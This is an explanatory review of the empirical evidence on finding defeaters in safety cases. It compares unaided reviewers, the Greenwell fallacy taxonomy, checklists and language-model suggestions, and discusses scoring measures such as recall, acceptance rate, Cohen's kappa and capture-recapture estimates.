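# How Well Different Techniques Find Defeaters in Safety Arguments: The Empirical Evidence

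## Defeaters and how a search for them is scored

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The broader term, assurance case, also covers arguments about security and other properties. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to a series of industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, and lists rail, nuclear power, aviation, medicine and defence among the industries that now use it. Safety cases are compulsory in some industries, and both the railway standard EN 50129 and the car standard ISO 26262 require one (Hobbs, 2015, *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*).

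A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, inference or piece of evidence in a safety case. Reviewers look for defeaters so that the authors can fix the case or the system before anyone relies on it. Some reviewers read the case unaided, while others work from a list of known errors, follow a set procedure or ask a language model for suggestions. Only a handful of studies measure how many defeaters these approaches find.

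### One claim about a drone

Authors can write a safety case as prose or draw it as a diagram. The most common notation for diagrams is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that connects a claim to the smaller claims beneath it, and a circle holds a reference to an item of evidence. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body, publishes the definition of the notation. Its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) stresses that drawing an argument in GSN does nothing to establish its truth.

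*CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) uses the example of a claim that a drone's battery has enough charge to complete its mission. Suppose the evidence is a pre-flight log in which the battery monitor read 95%, and the argument relies on a rule that the drone has enough charge if the monitor reads at least 90% at take-off. A critic can attack the claim, the log or the rule, and *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) names each kind of attack.

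| Target | Kind of defeater | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim: the drone has enough charge | Rebutting: a reason to think the claim false | Unless the planned route takes more energy than a full battery holds |
| The evidence: the monitor read 95% | Undermining: a reason to distrust the evidence | But the battery monitor is out of calibration |
| The rule: 90% at take-off is enough | Undercutting: a condition under which the evidence is sound and the conclusion still doubtful | Unless the 90% figure comes from flights in still air and this mission meets a strong headwind |

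The calibration doubt comes from Gohar and Lutz, who do not classify it by kind. The other two doubts are invented to match it. Which kind the calibration doubt belongs to depends on how the author structured the argument. When the log is cited as evidence, a badly calibrated monitor undermines that evidence. If the author had asserted the claim without citing the log, the same doubt could only have attacked the claim itself.

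Other writers classify defeaters differently. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) has only two kinds, and counts evidence too weak for the required confidence as undercutting. *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* has five, because it splits undercutting into three. SCSC's standard defines rebuttal and undercutting differently in separate chapters, and its contributors acknowledge the conflict in a footnote and promise to resolve it. Counts of undercutting defeaters in different studies may therefore cover different things.

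Goodenough and colleagues' three kinds of defeater also belong to eliminative argumentation (EA), a method and notation that writes defeaters into the argument and gains confidence by removing them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists EA's components as claims, evidence, inference rules, defeaters and argument terminators, which close off a branch. An EA diagram shows why the claim holds, as a GSN diagram normally does, but also why someone might think it fails and what removed each doubt. GSN has had an extension for such challenges since the 2021 version of the standard.

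### Why the quality of the search matters

The usual reason given for searching for defeaters is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone writing a safety case to show that a system is safe can easily overlook signs that it is not. The usual example is the Nimrod, a military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Investigators found that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", and that this assumption had fatally weakened its safety case (recounted in Khakzad Shahandashti, 2024, *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*).

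*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the criticisms of safety cases and credits the point to Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who made it in 2011. Hobbs cites research indicating that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a case free of the bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins find some of the other objections to safety cases easy to reject, but call this one credible. However, in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf do not suffer badly from the bias if it is such a big problem. The question somewhat weakens the view that safety cases are worse than other routes to approval, but it gives no reason to think that the people who write and review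 safety cases are free of the bias.

As a remedy, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, want developers to generate doubts deliberately and investigate them vigorously. They liken a defeater in an argument to a hazard in a system, which engineers already search for routinely. The remedy helps only if the searcher finds something, and a biased author may search with the same bias. Gohar and Lutz raise this concern about manual search, which relies on the analyst's judgement, experience and creativity. Bloomfield and colleagues' report covers how to draw, record and assess defeaters once someone has found them, but leaves search methods to a separate document.

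A search for defeaters can also serve as evidence in the argument. Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a medical device with a keypad. One claim is that the keypad markings are unambiguous, and part of the evidence is that expert reviewers looked for ambiguities and found none. They raise an undercutting defeater against this, "Unless the review process was deficient", and remove it by claiming that the reviewers followed accepted practice for such reviews. But the weight of the evidence depends on how often such a review catches an ambiguous marking, and following accepted practice doesn't establish that.

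How much the statement "we searched for defeaters and found none" should reassure a reader depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a case contains one serious defeater, and that a search would find such a defeater with probability r and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the case still contains the defeater is (1 − r) / (2 − r). This is about 9% when r is 0.9, but 41% when r is 0.3, which is not much below the original 50%.

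EA's measure of confidence also depends on how thoroughly reviewers search for doubts. Goodenough and colleagues write confidence as i|n, read "i out of n" and not as a fraction, where n is the number of doubts reviewers have identified and i the number they have removed. A reviewer who thinks of only two doubts and removes both reports 2|2, which counts as total confidence, while one who thinks of twenty and removes eighteen reports 18|20. Goodenough and colleagues say they care mainly about the number of doubts left, but the less thorough reviewer does better on that measure too, with none left instead of two. Reviewers can also inflate confidence by adding doubts that are easy to remove. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and asks reviewers to record a justified rationale for each defeater they include or dismiss.

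It is therefore important to know how good a search is, but Habli and colleagues observe that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they are effective.

### What each technique gives the searcher

An unaided reviewer has only the case and their own knowledge. A fallacy taxonomy adds a classified list of reasoning errors that the reviewer can compare with each step of the argument. Greenwell and colleagues compiled the best-known list for safety arguments, and *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) adopts their terms for one of its seven categories. A checklist gives the reviewer questions to answer or items to tick off, which can cover missing evidence as well as bad logic.

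A structured procedure sets the order in which reviewers work. In SCSC's staged review, reviewers first make sure they understand the argument, then check its form, ask whether enough of it is spelled out, try to defeat it, and finally audit the evidence. In EA, the reviewer instead looks for counter-examples to each claim, reasons to distrust each item of evidence, and conditions under which each inference rule fails.

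A language model gives the reviewer fully formed candidate defeaters. Gohar and Lutz give the model one claim at a time and instruct it to act as an expert safety analyst and list all the unique defeaters. The reviewer then mostly has to reject the bad suggestions, whereas someone using a checklist still has to think of the doubts.

### Four measures

Researchers score a search for defeaters by comparing its results with a reference set, which contains the defeaters already recorded for the case, or by asking judges what they think of the results.

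- Recall = reference defeaters that the technique finds ÷ all defeaters in the reference set.
- Acceptance rate = proposed defeaters that the judges think worth keeping ÷ all proposed defeaters.
- Unique contribution of a technique = valid defeaters that it finds − those among them that any other technique in the comparison also finds.
- Cohen's kappa: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance. p_o is the share of items on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each accepts an item. If one rater accepts a share a of the items and the other accepts a share b, then p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

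To measure recall, someone has to decide what counts as finding a defeater. "The readings may be off" might or might not match "the battery monitor is out of calibration", and a researcher who credits partial matches will report a higher recall than one who does not. Bloomfield and colleagues allow a reviewer to enter a defeater as vague as "I think there's something missing here", which is sensible during a review but nearly impossible to score.

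### An invented comparison

The following numbers are invented. Two techniques, A and B, are used to search the same case, for which earlier reviewers compiled a reference set of 20 defeaters. Judges then rate every defeater proposed using A or B, and accept all those that match the reference set and some new ones.

| | Technique A | Technique B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed defeaters | 60 | 15 |
| Matches with the reference set of 20 | 14 | 9 |
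| Proposals that the judges accept | 24 | 12 |
| Recall | 14/20 = 70% | 9/20 = 45% |
| Acceptance rate | 24/60 = 40% | 12/15 = 80% |
| Accepted defeaters that both find | 8 | 8 |
| Unique contribution | 24 − 8 = 16 | 12 − 8 = 4 |

Technique A clearly has higher recall than B but a lower acceptance rate, so someone promoting either technique could cite an accurate figure and omit the unfavorable one.

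Which number matters more depends on how much harm a missed defeater would do and how much work a false alarm creates. A's users have to reject 36 bad proposals, compared with three for B's users. Under Assurance 2.0, the method that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, each rejection takes work, because a doubt that nobody has investigated leaves the claim it touches unsupported, along with every claim above it up to the top of the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which deals with the most advanced AI systems, says a case is incomplete until its authors have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. But A finds five more reference defeaters than B, and if one of them would bring down an aircraft, finding it justifies rejecting 36 bad proposals. A team that used only A would still miss four valid defeaters that B finds.

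The acceptance rate also doesn't show how much the judges disagreed. Suppose two judges rate A's 60 proposals. Both accept 20, both reject 28, and they split on 12, with each accepting six that the other rejects. They agree on 48, so p_o is 0.80. Each accepts 26, which makes p_e about 0.51 and kappa about 0.59. The 24 acceptances in the table then depend on some rule or discussion that settled the 12 disputed cases. A's acceptance rate would have been 33% if the researchers had required both judges to accept a proposal, and 53% if they had required only one.

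Kappa can be low even when judges agree on most proposals. If two judges each accept 95 proposals out of 100 and agree on 90 of them, their kappa is slightly below zero, because judges who accept nearly everything would agree about that often by chance. A high kappa is evidence only that the judges are consistent, since judges with the same training can be wrong about the same defeater.

### Why nobody can measure recall against every real defeater

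Recall in the full sense is the share of all real defeaters of a safety case that a technique finds. No study can measure it, because nobody has the full list, and compiling one would require a technique that finds every real defeater.

The list of possible defeaters probably has no end. Safety arguments are generally inductive, according to SCSC, meaning that true premises make the conclusion probable without proving it, so a critic can in theory always introduce another undercutting argument. The standard therefore recommends using some judgement rather than seeking an unattainable proof. Goodenough and colleagues concede that doubts could in principle continue forever, but in practice refinement stops when people judge that further doubts no longer seem credible. SCSC also calls finding counter-evidence one of the hardest parts of the work, because the search is open-ended and a reviewer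 needs extensive knowledge of the field to notice what a case leaves out.

Even a finite list of defeaters would have no natural unit for counting them. One of the keypad diagrams contains eight defeaters, but Goodenough and colleagues count six because more specific doubts have replaced two general ones. Two people who saw the same flaws would score a search against different totals if one wrote the reference set at the general level and the other at the specific level.

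Researchers therefore use a substitute for the full set of defeaters, and their choice limits what the score measures. If they use defeaters already on record, recall measures how much of an earlier search a technique repeats. A good defeater that the earlier searchers missed earns no credit, and a flaw that every search has missed doesn't affect the score. In Gohar and Lutz's drone battery study, for example, one author supplied 20 reference defeaters, and a language model then produced five more that the authors judged feasible. If researchers use judges instead, new finds get credit, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure misses because judges can rate only what was proposed. Planted flaws, which a researcher puts into a text on purpose, give a known total, but only of the flaws the researcher thought to plant.

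Adding new finds to the reference set helps a little. In the invented comparison, A and B together produce 12 accepted defeaters that were not in the original 20, which brings the set to 32. A's recall then rises from 70% to 75% and B's falls from 45% to 37.5%, although their outputs have not changed. A third technique that took no part would now be scored against a set built partly from A's and B's finds.

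The overlap between searchers gives a rough estimate of the total number of defeaters, in the same way that ecologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. A has 24 valid defeaters, B has 12, and they share 8, so the estimate is 24 × 12 / 8 = 36. Together they found 28, which would leave eight that both missed, four of which are in the original reference set. The estimate assumes that A and B search independently and that all defeaters are equally easy to find, but neither assumption is likely to hold. A defeater that takes deep knowledge of the battery is hard for almost everyone to find, so searchers tend to miss the same ones, and the estimate comes out too low.

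## Unaided reviewers and the safety-argument fallacy taxonomy

Engineers mostly check a safety case by asking someone to read it. Every participant in the interview study *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) named review as a way to gain confidence in a case. One thought nothing was better than an open discussion between the case's authors and several reviewers. Participants usually distinguished reviews that question the argument from those that only check spelling, grammar or notation, and some had reservations about review in general. Twelve participants (63%) had argued against the claims in a case. The study shows that practitioners rely on review, but it doesn't measure how many flaws a reviewer finds.

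The main source on unaided reviewers is a small study by four researchers at the University of Virginia and NASA. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) reports what two of them found when they separately read the same three safety cases, and presents the list of fallacies they built afterwards.

### Two readers and three safety cases

Greenwell and colleagues had analysed accidents involving safety-critical systems, including one caused partly by a failed altitude warning system, and suspected that fallacies were common in safety arguments. They found eight publicly available arguments, from fields including rail, nuclear engineering and car manufacture, and picked three that readers could follow without expert knowledge of the field.

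- The separation case argued for reducing the minimum vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace, so that more of them could fly at once. The readers covered the nine pages drawn in GSN.
- The whole-airspace case was a preliminary study of how to argue that European airspace would stay as safe under one air traffic organisation as under many. The readers covered two pages of GSN.
- The waste case argued that the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland, could safely hold a radioactive waste store for at least ten million years. It ran to 22 pages of bulleted prose.

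Each of the two readers highlighted passages whose reasoning he thought faulty and noted what was wrong with them. They then merged their notes and agreed which ones described real fallacies, using names for the fallacies from a textbook by the philosopher T. Edward Damer. This counts as unaided review, although both readers knew some of the philosophical literature on fallacies, which many safety engineers do not.

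Each cell in the table gives reviewer A's count, reviewer B's count and the combined count, with fallacies found by both reviewers counted once.

| Fallacy | Separation case | Whole-airspace case | Waste case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 5 / 15 / 16 | – | – |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 / 0 / 3 | – | – |
| Red herring | 1 / 0 / 1 | 4 / 0 / 4 | – |
| Fallacious use of language | 2 / 2 / 4 | 2 / 6 / 6 | – |
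| Hasty inductive generalization | 4 / 0 / 4 | – | – |
| Fallacy of composition | – | 2 / 2 / 2 | – |
| Omission of key evidence | 0 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 / 2 | 2 / 0 / 2 |
| Arguing from ignorance | – | – | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| Total | 15 / 18 / 29 | 10 / 8 / 14 | 3 / 0 / 2 |

An argument uses the wrong reasons when its premises don't bear on its claim. One claim in the separation case, for instance, was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of the four premises for this claim stated only that various aspects of the training had been specified. A fallacy of composition infers that a whole has some property because its parts do. Both arguments in the whole-airspace case committed this fallacy by ignoring interactions between regions, such as when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next region.

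Most of these findings are undercutting defeaters in Goodenough and colleagues' sense. Greenwell and colleagues set out to examine the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems, so the readers were not looking for facts that would make a claim false.

The readers agreed on very little. In the separation case, one reader made 15 findings and the other made 18. Of the 29 distinct findings, they shared only four, all instances of using the wrong reasons. Each also flagged two passages for ambiguous language, but not the same two. In the whole-airspace case, they shared four of 14 findings. In the waste case, B found nothing and A made three comments. The two later decided that one of those comments objected to valid reasoning. These figures are not enough to calculate Cohen's kappa, which also requires the number of steps that neither reader flagged.

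Graydon remarks in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that perfect agreement should not be expected, because one bad step can fit the definitions of several fallacies. This is a better explanation of why two readers would give a flaw different names than of why only one of them would notice it. The overlap may still be larger than the tallies show, because if A and B flagged the same step under different names, the combined count may include it twice.

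The two readers also judged their own findings, and they belonged to a team that expected to find fallacies. Independent judges might have rejected more than the one comment the paper reports as withdrawn.

### One inference, fifteen times

Fifteen of the 16 instances of using the wrong reasons involved a single inference that the separation case repeated. A flagged the first few and then chose to ignore the rest, while B flagged every one. This choice has a large effect on the numbers, but neither option is wrong. An author who must revise each occurrence would prefer B's list, while one who can repair them all at once needs to hear about the inference only once.

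B flagged all 15 occurrences of the repeated inference, which were B's whole tally for that fallacy. The published counts therefore imply that only A flagged the sixteenth instance and that A also flagged four of the 15. Counting the repeated inference once reduces the 29 findings in the separation case to 15. A found 12 of these and B found four, including one that both found.

Across all three cases, excluding the withdrawn comment, A made 27 findings and B made 26. But when the repeated inference is counted only once, A has 24 distinct findings and B has 12, out of 31 in total. Greenwell and colleagues also noticed that A found a greater variety of fallacies, and suggest that A's longer experience with logic and argumentation may be the reason. This is only a plausible guess, because the study had just one reader of each kind.

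The same inference also underlies the paper's statement that two-thirds of the fallacies in the separation case were fallacies of relevance, in which the premises have no bearing on the claim. If that inference is counted only once, at most six of 15 fallacies are in that group.

The number of fallacies found per page varied even more between cases than between readers. The pair found seven per page in the whole-airspace case, about three per page in the separation case (fewer than two if the repeated inference counts once) and one per eleven pages in the waste case. Both readers thought the waste case was the most compelling of the three, which may fully explain its low rate. But it was also the only one they read as prose, which doesn't set out each step for inspection as a GSN diagram does. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of an argument's quality from that of its format.

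### Estimating what both readers missed

The invented comparison's method of estimating a total from overlapping searches is called capture-recapture, and it can be applied to the 2006 tallies. It treats B's findings as a random sample of all the flaws in the case. In the separation case, A found four of B's 18, which suggests that A found about 22% of all the flaws. If A's 15 findings are 22% of the total, the total is 15 × 18 / 4, or about 68. For the whole-airspace case, the same calculation gives 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. It gives no estimate for the waste case, where the readers had no findings in common.

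At face value, the figures mean that the two readers together missed 39 flaws in the separation case and six in the whole-airspace case. The following recalculations show that the figure of 39 is close to worthless.

| Treatment of the repeated inference | A | B | Both | Combined | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published, with A flagging 4 of 15 and B all 15 | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 | 68 |
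| As if A had flagged all 15 too | 26 | 18 | 15 | 29 | 31 |
| Counted as one flaw | 12 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 48 |

The readers saw exactly the same flaws in the first two rows. The only difference is whether A kept writing down a flaw he had already noticed, and this determines whether the pair appears to have missed more than half of the flaws or almost none. The third row uses the most sensible unit, but its estimate depends on a single shared finding. The estimate would have been 24 with two shared findings, and impossible to calculate with none.

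The whole-airspace estimate is more robust. The two fallacies of composition are arguably the same oversight in two arguments, and merging them raises the estimate only from 20 to 21. Still, the estimate would have been 16 with one more shared finding and 27 with one fewer.

The method's assumptions of independence and equal difficulty probably fail here too. A and B both lacked expert knowledge of air traffic control, which lowers the estimates. But A flagged five red herrings across the three cases and B flagged none. If B wasn't looking for them, the overlap is small for a reason unrelated to how many flaws remain, and the estimates are too high. We can't tell from the data which error is larger.

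The tallies do support the more modest conclusion that one careful reader can miss much of what another finds. A team that had used only A would have missed seven of the 31 distinct findings, and one that had used only B would have missed 19. Two reviewers and three cases are too few to estimate how much a single reader misses in general.

### How 339 fallacies became 33

Having found fallacies in every case, Greenwell and colleagues set out to help other reviewers find them. They began with five general lists of fallacies, by Damer and four other writers, which have 339 entries between them, many of them duplicates. They then removed whole classes that they thought safety arguments would not contain:

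- Emotional appeals, such as scare tactics, and malicious fallacies, such as attacking the person. They assumed that safety arguments do not appeal to emotion or set out to deceive.
- Formal fallacies, which are errors in the logical form of a deductive argument. They reasoned that a purely deductive argument could go to a machine for checking.
- Most causal fallacies, such as taking what came before an event to be its cause. They thought that safety arguments rarely try to establish that one event caused another.

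These classes account for 132 entries. Two of the authors then removed 69 more for various reasons, and merging nearly identical fallacies eliminated another 34. The remaining 104 entries overlapped heavily and yielded 33 distinct fallacies.

Greenwell and colleagues first tried to sort the 33 fallacies under Damer's headings of relevance, acceptability and sufficiency. These headings describe how an argument fails, so a reviewer who doesn't yet know whether an argument fails can't use them to decide what to look for. Greenwell and colleagues therefore grouped the fallacies by the type of argument in which each tends to occur.

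| Category | What goes wrong | Fallacies listed |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | The claim reappears as a premise, or a definition makes it trivially true | Circular argument; circular definition |
| Diversionary arguments | Irrelevant material draws attention away from a weak claim | Irrelevant premise; verbose argument |
| Fallacious appeals | The argument cites an irrelevant authority, concept or comparison | Appeals to common practice, to an improper or anonymous authority, to money and to novelty; association; genetic fallacy |
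| Mathematical fallacies | The argument misuses probability or statistics | Faith in probability; gambler's fallacy; pseudo-precision; samples that are too small or unrepresentative |
| Unsupported assertions | The author states a claim without evidence | Arguing from ignorance; unjustified comparison; unjustified distinction |
| Anecdotal arguments | The claim holds in some circumstances, but nothing shows that it holds generally | Correlation taken for causation; damning the alternatives; false dichotomy; destroying the rule; destroying the exception |
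| Omission of key evidence | An otherwise complete argument lacks something it needs | The general form; composition; division; ignored counter-evidence; oversimplification |
| Linguistic fallacies | Wording leads the reader to an unwarranted conclusion | Ambiguity; equivocation; vagueness; suppressed quantification; vacuous explanation |

The list omits two of the types that the readers had just found. In the separation case, they found four hasty inductive generalizations and three instances of drawing the wrong conclusion. Together these make up seven of the 29 findings, or seven of 15 if the repeated inference counts once. Greenwell and colleagues define a hasty inductive generalization as offering too little evidence for a claim, and they left it out because that definition is broad enough to cover most of the other fallacies. This objection is much weaker against Graydon's narrower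 definition, which is claiming that something true of some members of a set is true of all of them. Drawing the wrong conclusion is among the 69 miscellaneous removals, with no reason given for it specifically. Those fallacies were supposed to be unlikely to occur in safety arguments, but A had found this one three times in nine pages.

A reviewer with the list might still catch these seven flaws under other names. For example, they could label a generalization from too few cases "insufficient sample size" and a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises "irrelevant premise". Nobody has reported whether reviewers do this.

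Two more of the removals look questionable. The taxonomy omits wishful thinking because an author is very unlikely to write that a claim is true because he wants it to be. This is correct, but the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" did damage without anyone having to state the wish in the argument. The taxonomy also omits fallacies of refutation because refutations seldom appear in safety cases. However, a case written in eliminative argumentation contains many of them, since the author removes each doubt by refuting it, and any of those refutations can be flawed.

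### Using the list

A reviewer is meant to compare the argument with the eight categories and look up individual fallacies only where a category seems to fit. Greenwell and colleagues suggest an order. The reviewer first checks the structure for circularity, then asks whether the premises are relevant, especially if the argument is wordy. Next, the reviewer checks that any appeal to a standard, a common practice or a regulator is relevant to the system. If the argument uses statistical evidence, the reviewer checks for the mathematical fallacies. If a claim is unsupported or anecdotal, the reviewer looks for circumstances in which it fails. If the argument follows an accepted pattern, the reviewer makes sure the author has filled in the pattern properly and left out no evidence. Finally, the reviewer looks for vague terms that might have different meanings in different parts of the argument.

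Each entry has a name, a definition, examples from safety work and commentary on those examples. The sample entry is for arguing from ignorance, and its example is an author who claims that all credible hazards have been identified because there is no evidence of any others. Under the entry's definition, this is a fallacy unless the author cites a sufficiently exhaustive search that found no others.

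Knowing the fallacy's name and definition is not enough to decide whether a passage commits it. Graydon gives the example of a householder who concludes that there is no car in her garage because she looked inside and saw none. Her argument has much the same form as the fallacy, but it is sound, and how far to accept it depends on how well she searched. In such cases the reviewer has to judge the quality of somebody else's search, and can learn from the definition only that this judgement is needed. Arguing from ignorance was also the only charge that A and B withdrew.

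The list could help a reviewer find some of the defeaters in the drone battery example from the previous section. If the rule that 90% charge is enough comes from flights in still air, "unrepresentative sample" describes the problem exactly, and a reviewer checking the argument against the mathematical fallacies could well notice it. "Omission of key evidence" might lead the reviewer to ask what the argument lacks, but the reviewer would still have to think of battery monitors drifting out of calibration. No entry points to the possibility that the planned route takes more energy than a full battery holds, because that isn't an error of reasoning.

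### The trial that was meant to test it

Knight, Greenwell and Holloway (2005) first demonstrated the taxonomy in a technical report, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by applying it to the same three safety cases they had studied beforehand. This could not show whether the taxonomy helps, because a list adapted to the flaws in those cases should fit them, and the people applying it already knew where the flaws were.

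When Greenwell and colleagues presented the taxonomy at a system safety conference in Albuquerque in 2006, they announced a planned experiment to measure how much it improved reviewers' accuracy. Students and professional engineers would review a set of safety arguments and mark the ones they thought fallacious. The researchers would then compare the scores of an experimental group and a control group.

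This design would have fixed several weaknesses of the original study. The participants would not have been the authors or judged their own findings, and a control group would have separated the effect of the list from the reader's skill. If some of the arguments were sound, the researchers could also have counted false alarms, which matter because a reviewer who has just read 33 definitions may start to see fallacies in arguments like the householder's. Unless the researchers also asked for explanations, they would not have known whether a participant who marked an argument as fallacious had noticed the right flaw.

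Searches turn up no report of the results. The most likely place for them is the doctoral dissertation of Greenwell, then a PhD candidate at Virginia, but searches don't turn up the dissertation either. The trials may still have taken place, but there is no known published figure for how many more flaws a reviewer finds with the taxonomy than without it.

No later trial of a fallacy list on safety arguments has been found either. Hobbs ran an experiment with safety cases, but it tested whether notation influences how people structure an argument. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, whose literature search covered 2004 to 2024 and included the term "fallacies", still finds that the search for defeaters lacks structure.

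Some later work tries to automate the search for fallacies. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) objects that manual review requires expensive expertise, and proposes expressing arguments in predicate logic so that a program can find the fallacies. *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations* (Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez) addresses one fallacy from the taxonomy, in arguments that a developer followed the process a standard prescribes. Such arguments are well suited to automation because the standard specifies what the process should include.

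Graydon doubts that logic checkers can do much about the flaws that reviewers actually find. He surveyed twenty papers that propose formalizing safety arguments, in whole or in part, and only one tried to show that the errors a proof checker could catch are a real problem, citing the 2006 study. But he went through the 45 findings and judged that none of the seven kinds was strictly formal. A checker works on the form of an argument, without access to what the words refer to. Given the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, a program will correctly deduce that the Desert Bank is next to a river, and it takes a human reader to notice that "bank" has changed its meaning.

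Graydon's analysis is persuasive about proof checkers, but the evidence behind it is thin. Two readers who found no formal fallacies in three cases may have missed some, and he notes that nobody knows how good people are at spotting them. He suggests an experiment in which one group of volunteers reviews an argument for informal fallacies only and another group reviews it for both kinds. The researchers would record the time each group took and the formal fallacies missed. That would measure how much longer a review takes when people also look for formal errors by hand, but it would not test whether a fallacy list is useful.

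### Teaching people to recognise fallacies

In related work, psychologists and educators have tested whether people recognise fallacies better after a lesson about them. In the most relevant experiment, reported in *Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news*, Hruschka and Appel (2023) gave 116 people a 30-minute written lesson on either informal fallacies or fake news. A week later, the fallacy group was better at identifying fallacious arguments.

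The effect lasted a week after only half an hour's reading, which is encouraging for training reviewers quickly. It is less clear whether the skill carried over to another task. People who were better at identifying fallacies were also better at telling real news from fake, but careful readers may simply be good at both. The two groups did equally well on the news task. Since the comparison group had just had a lesson on fake news, the fallacy lesson may have been as useful as a dedicated one. But the experiment had no untaught group, so it is also possible that neither lesson helped. The experiment was also too small, at 116 people, to rule out a modest difference between the lessons. With two equal groups, an experiment of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and a much lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

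Other attempts to improve people's reasoning have been less successful. *Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy* asked participants to judge textbook fallacies and reasonable arguments either by first impressions or by careful deliberation. Those told to deliberate took longer but did not change their minds more often. Telling reviewers to read a safety case more critically may likewise slow them down without helping them find more defeaters. *Can video lectures on enthymemes improve adult learners' critical thinking* (2024) tested lessons on enthymemes, arguments with an unstated premise. Finding unstated premises is close to what a reviewer does when looking for omitted evidence. The researchers call their material "a kind of counterexample of what should be done" and suggest that more in-depth or interactive teaching may be necessary.

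Even a large effect in a classroom would be hard to translate into defeaters found, because somebody has already picked out the passages in a quiz. Reboot Foundation's *Improving Critical Thinking Skills* (2022) used one of the more demanding formats. Participants answered six items before the lesson and six after, saying whether there was a problem with someone's conclusion and explaining it. Requiring an explanation makes it harder to score by guessing. But every item describes a fallacious interpretation, so the test can't measure how often people object to sound reasoning.

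Wrongly flagging sound reasoning matters much more in a long document, where most of the steps are sound. Suppose a reader correctly classifies 80% of fallacious arguments and 80% of sound ones. In a quiz with ten of each, the reader flags eight fallacies and two sound arguments, so 80% of the flags are right. In a hypothetical safety case with 200 steps, ten of them flawed, the reader also flags eight of the ten flaws, but flags 38 sound steps as well, so only 17% of the flags are right. Somebody has to investigate those false alarms, and a reader who becomes more cautious to avoid them will miss more of the flaws.

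Quiz writers also choose examples with a clear answer, whereas A and B, who both knew something about fallacies, could not agree at first on which passages of the separation case were ambiguous. A quiz item usually contains everything needed to answer it, but the whole-airspace case never mentions the handover of aircraft between regions, so a reader has to know that handovers happen to notice that the argument ignores them. Benchmarks in which language models label fallacies in short passages have much the same limits as the quizzes. Experiments with checklists in software inspection are closer to a reviewer's work because participants search a whole document.

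## Checklists compared with unaided review

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which some reviewers check a safety case with a checklist and others check the same case without one. Several groups have written criteria for reviewing safety cases, but the only evaluations found in searches apply the criteria to example cases or ask language models to apply them. The closest controlled evidence comes from software engineering. In the 1990s, researchers gave the same requirements documents to readers with and without checklists, and the readers with checklists did not find more faults.

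### Review criteria for safety cases

*Criteria to Systematically Evaluate (Safety) Assurance Cases* rests on the premise that judging a safety case involves more than measuring confidence in its conclusion, and that explicit criteria make the judgment more systematic. Some of its criteria concern a case's structure and others its content. In the McMaster University doctoral thesis *Assurance Case Templates*, Chowdhury (2021) tried criteria of this kind on two safety cases that other people had written. One was a preliminary case for tracking aircraft on the ground at airports. The other was for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft in African airspace, and was much like the European separation case that Greenwell and colleagues' two readers reviewed. Chowdhury checked the African case against only two criteria, both structural.

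This exercise shows that someone who knows the criteria well can apply them to a real case. It has the same weakness as the first demonstration of the fallacy taxonomy. Nobody read the two cases without the criteria, so it is unknown which of the problems an unaided reviewer would have missed.

Newer work does not settle whether checklists improve on unaided review. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) offers guidance on evaluating the claims and evidence in safety cases for self-driving vehicles, but searches found no trial comparing assessors who follow it with assessors who don't. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) turns established review criteria into rules for language models, and tests how well the models apply them rather than whether they help human reviewers.

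### Three ways to read a requirements document

A requirements specification states what software must do. Like a safety case, it is a long document that engineers check mainly by reading, and errors they miss can remain in the finished system. *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) tested three ways of reading such specifications with 48 graduate students in computer science. *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter and Votta, 1998) repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company.

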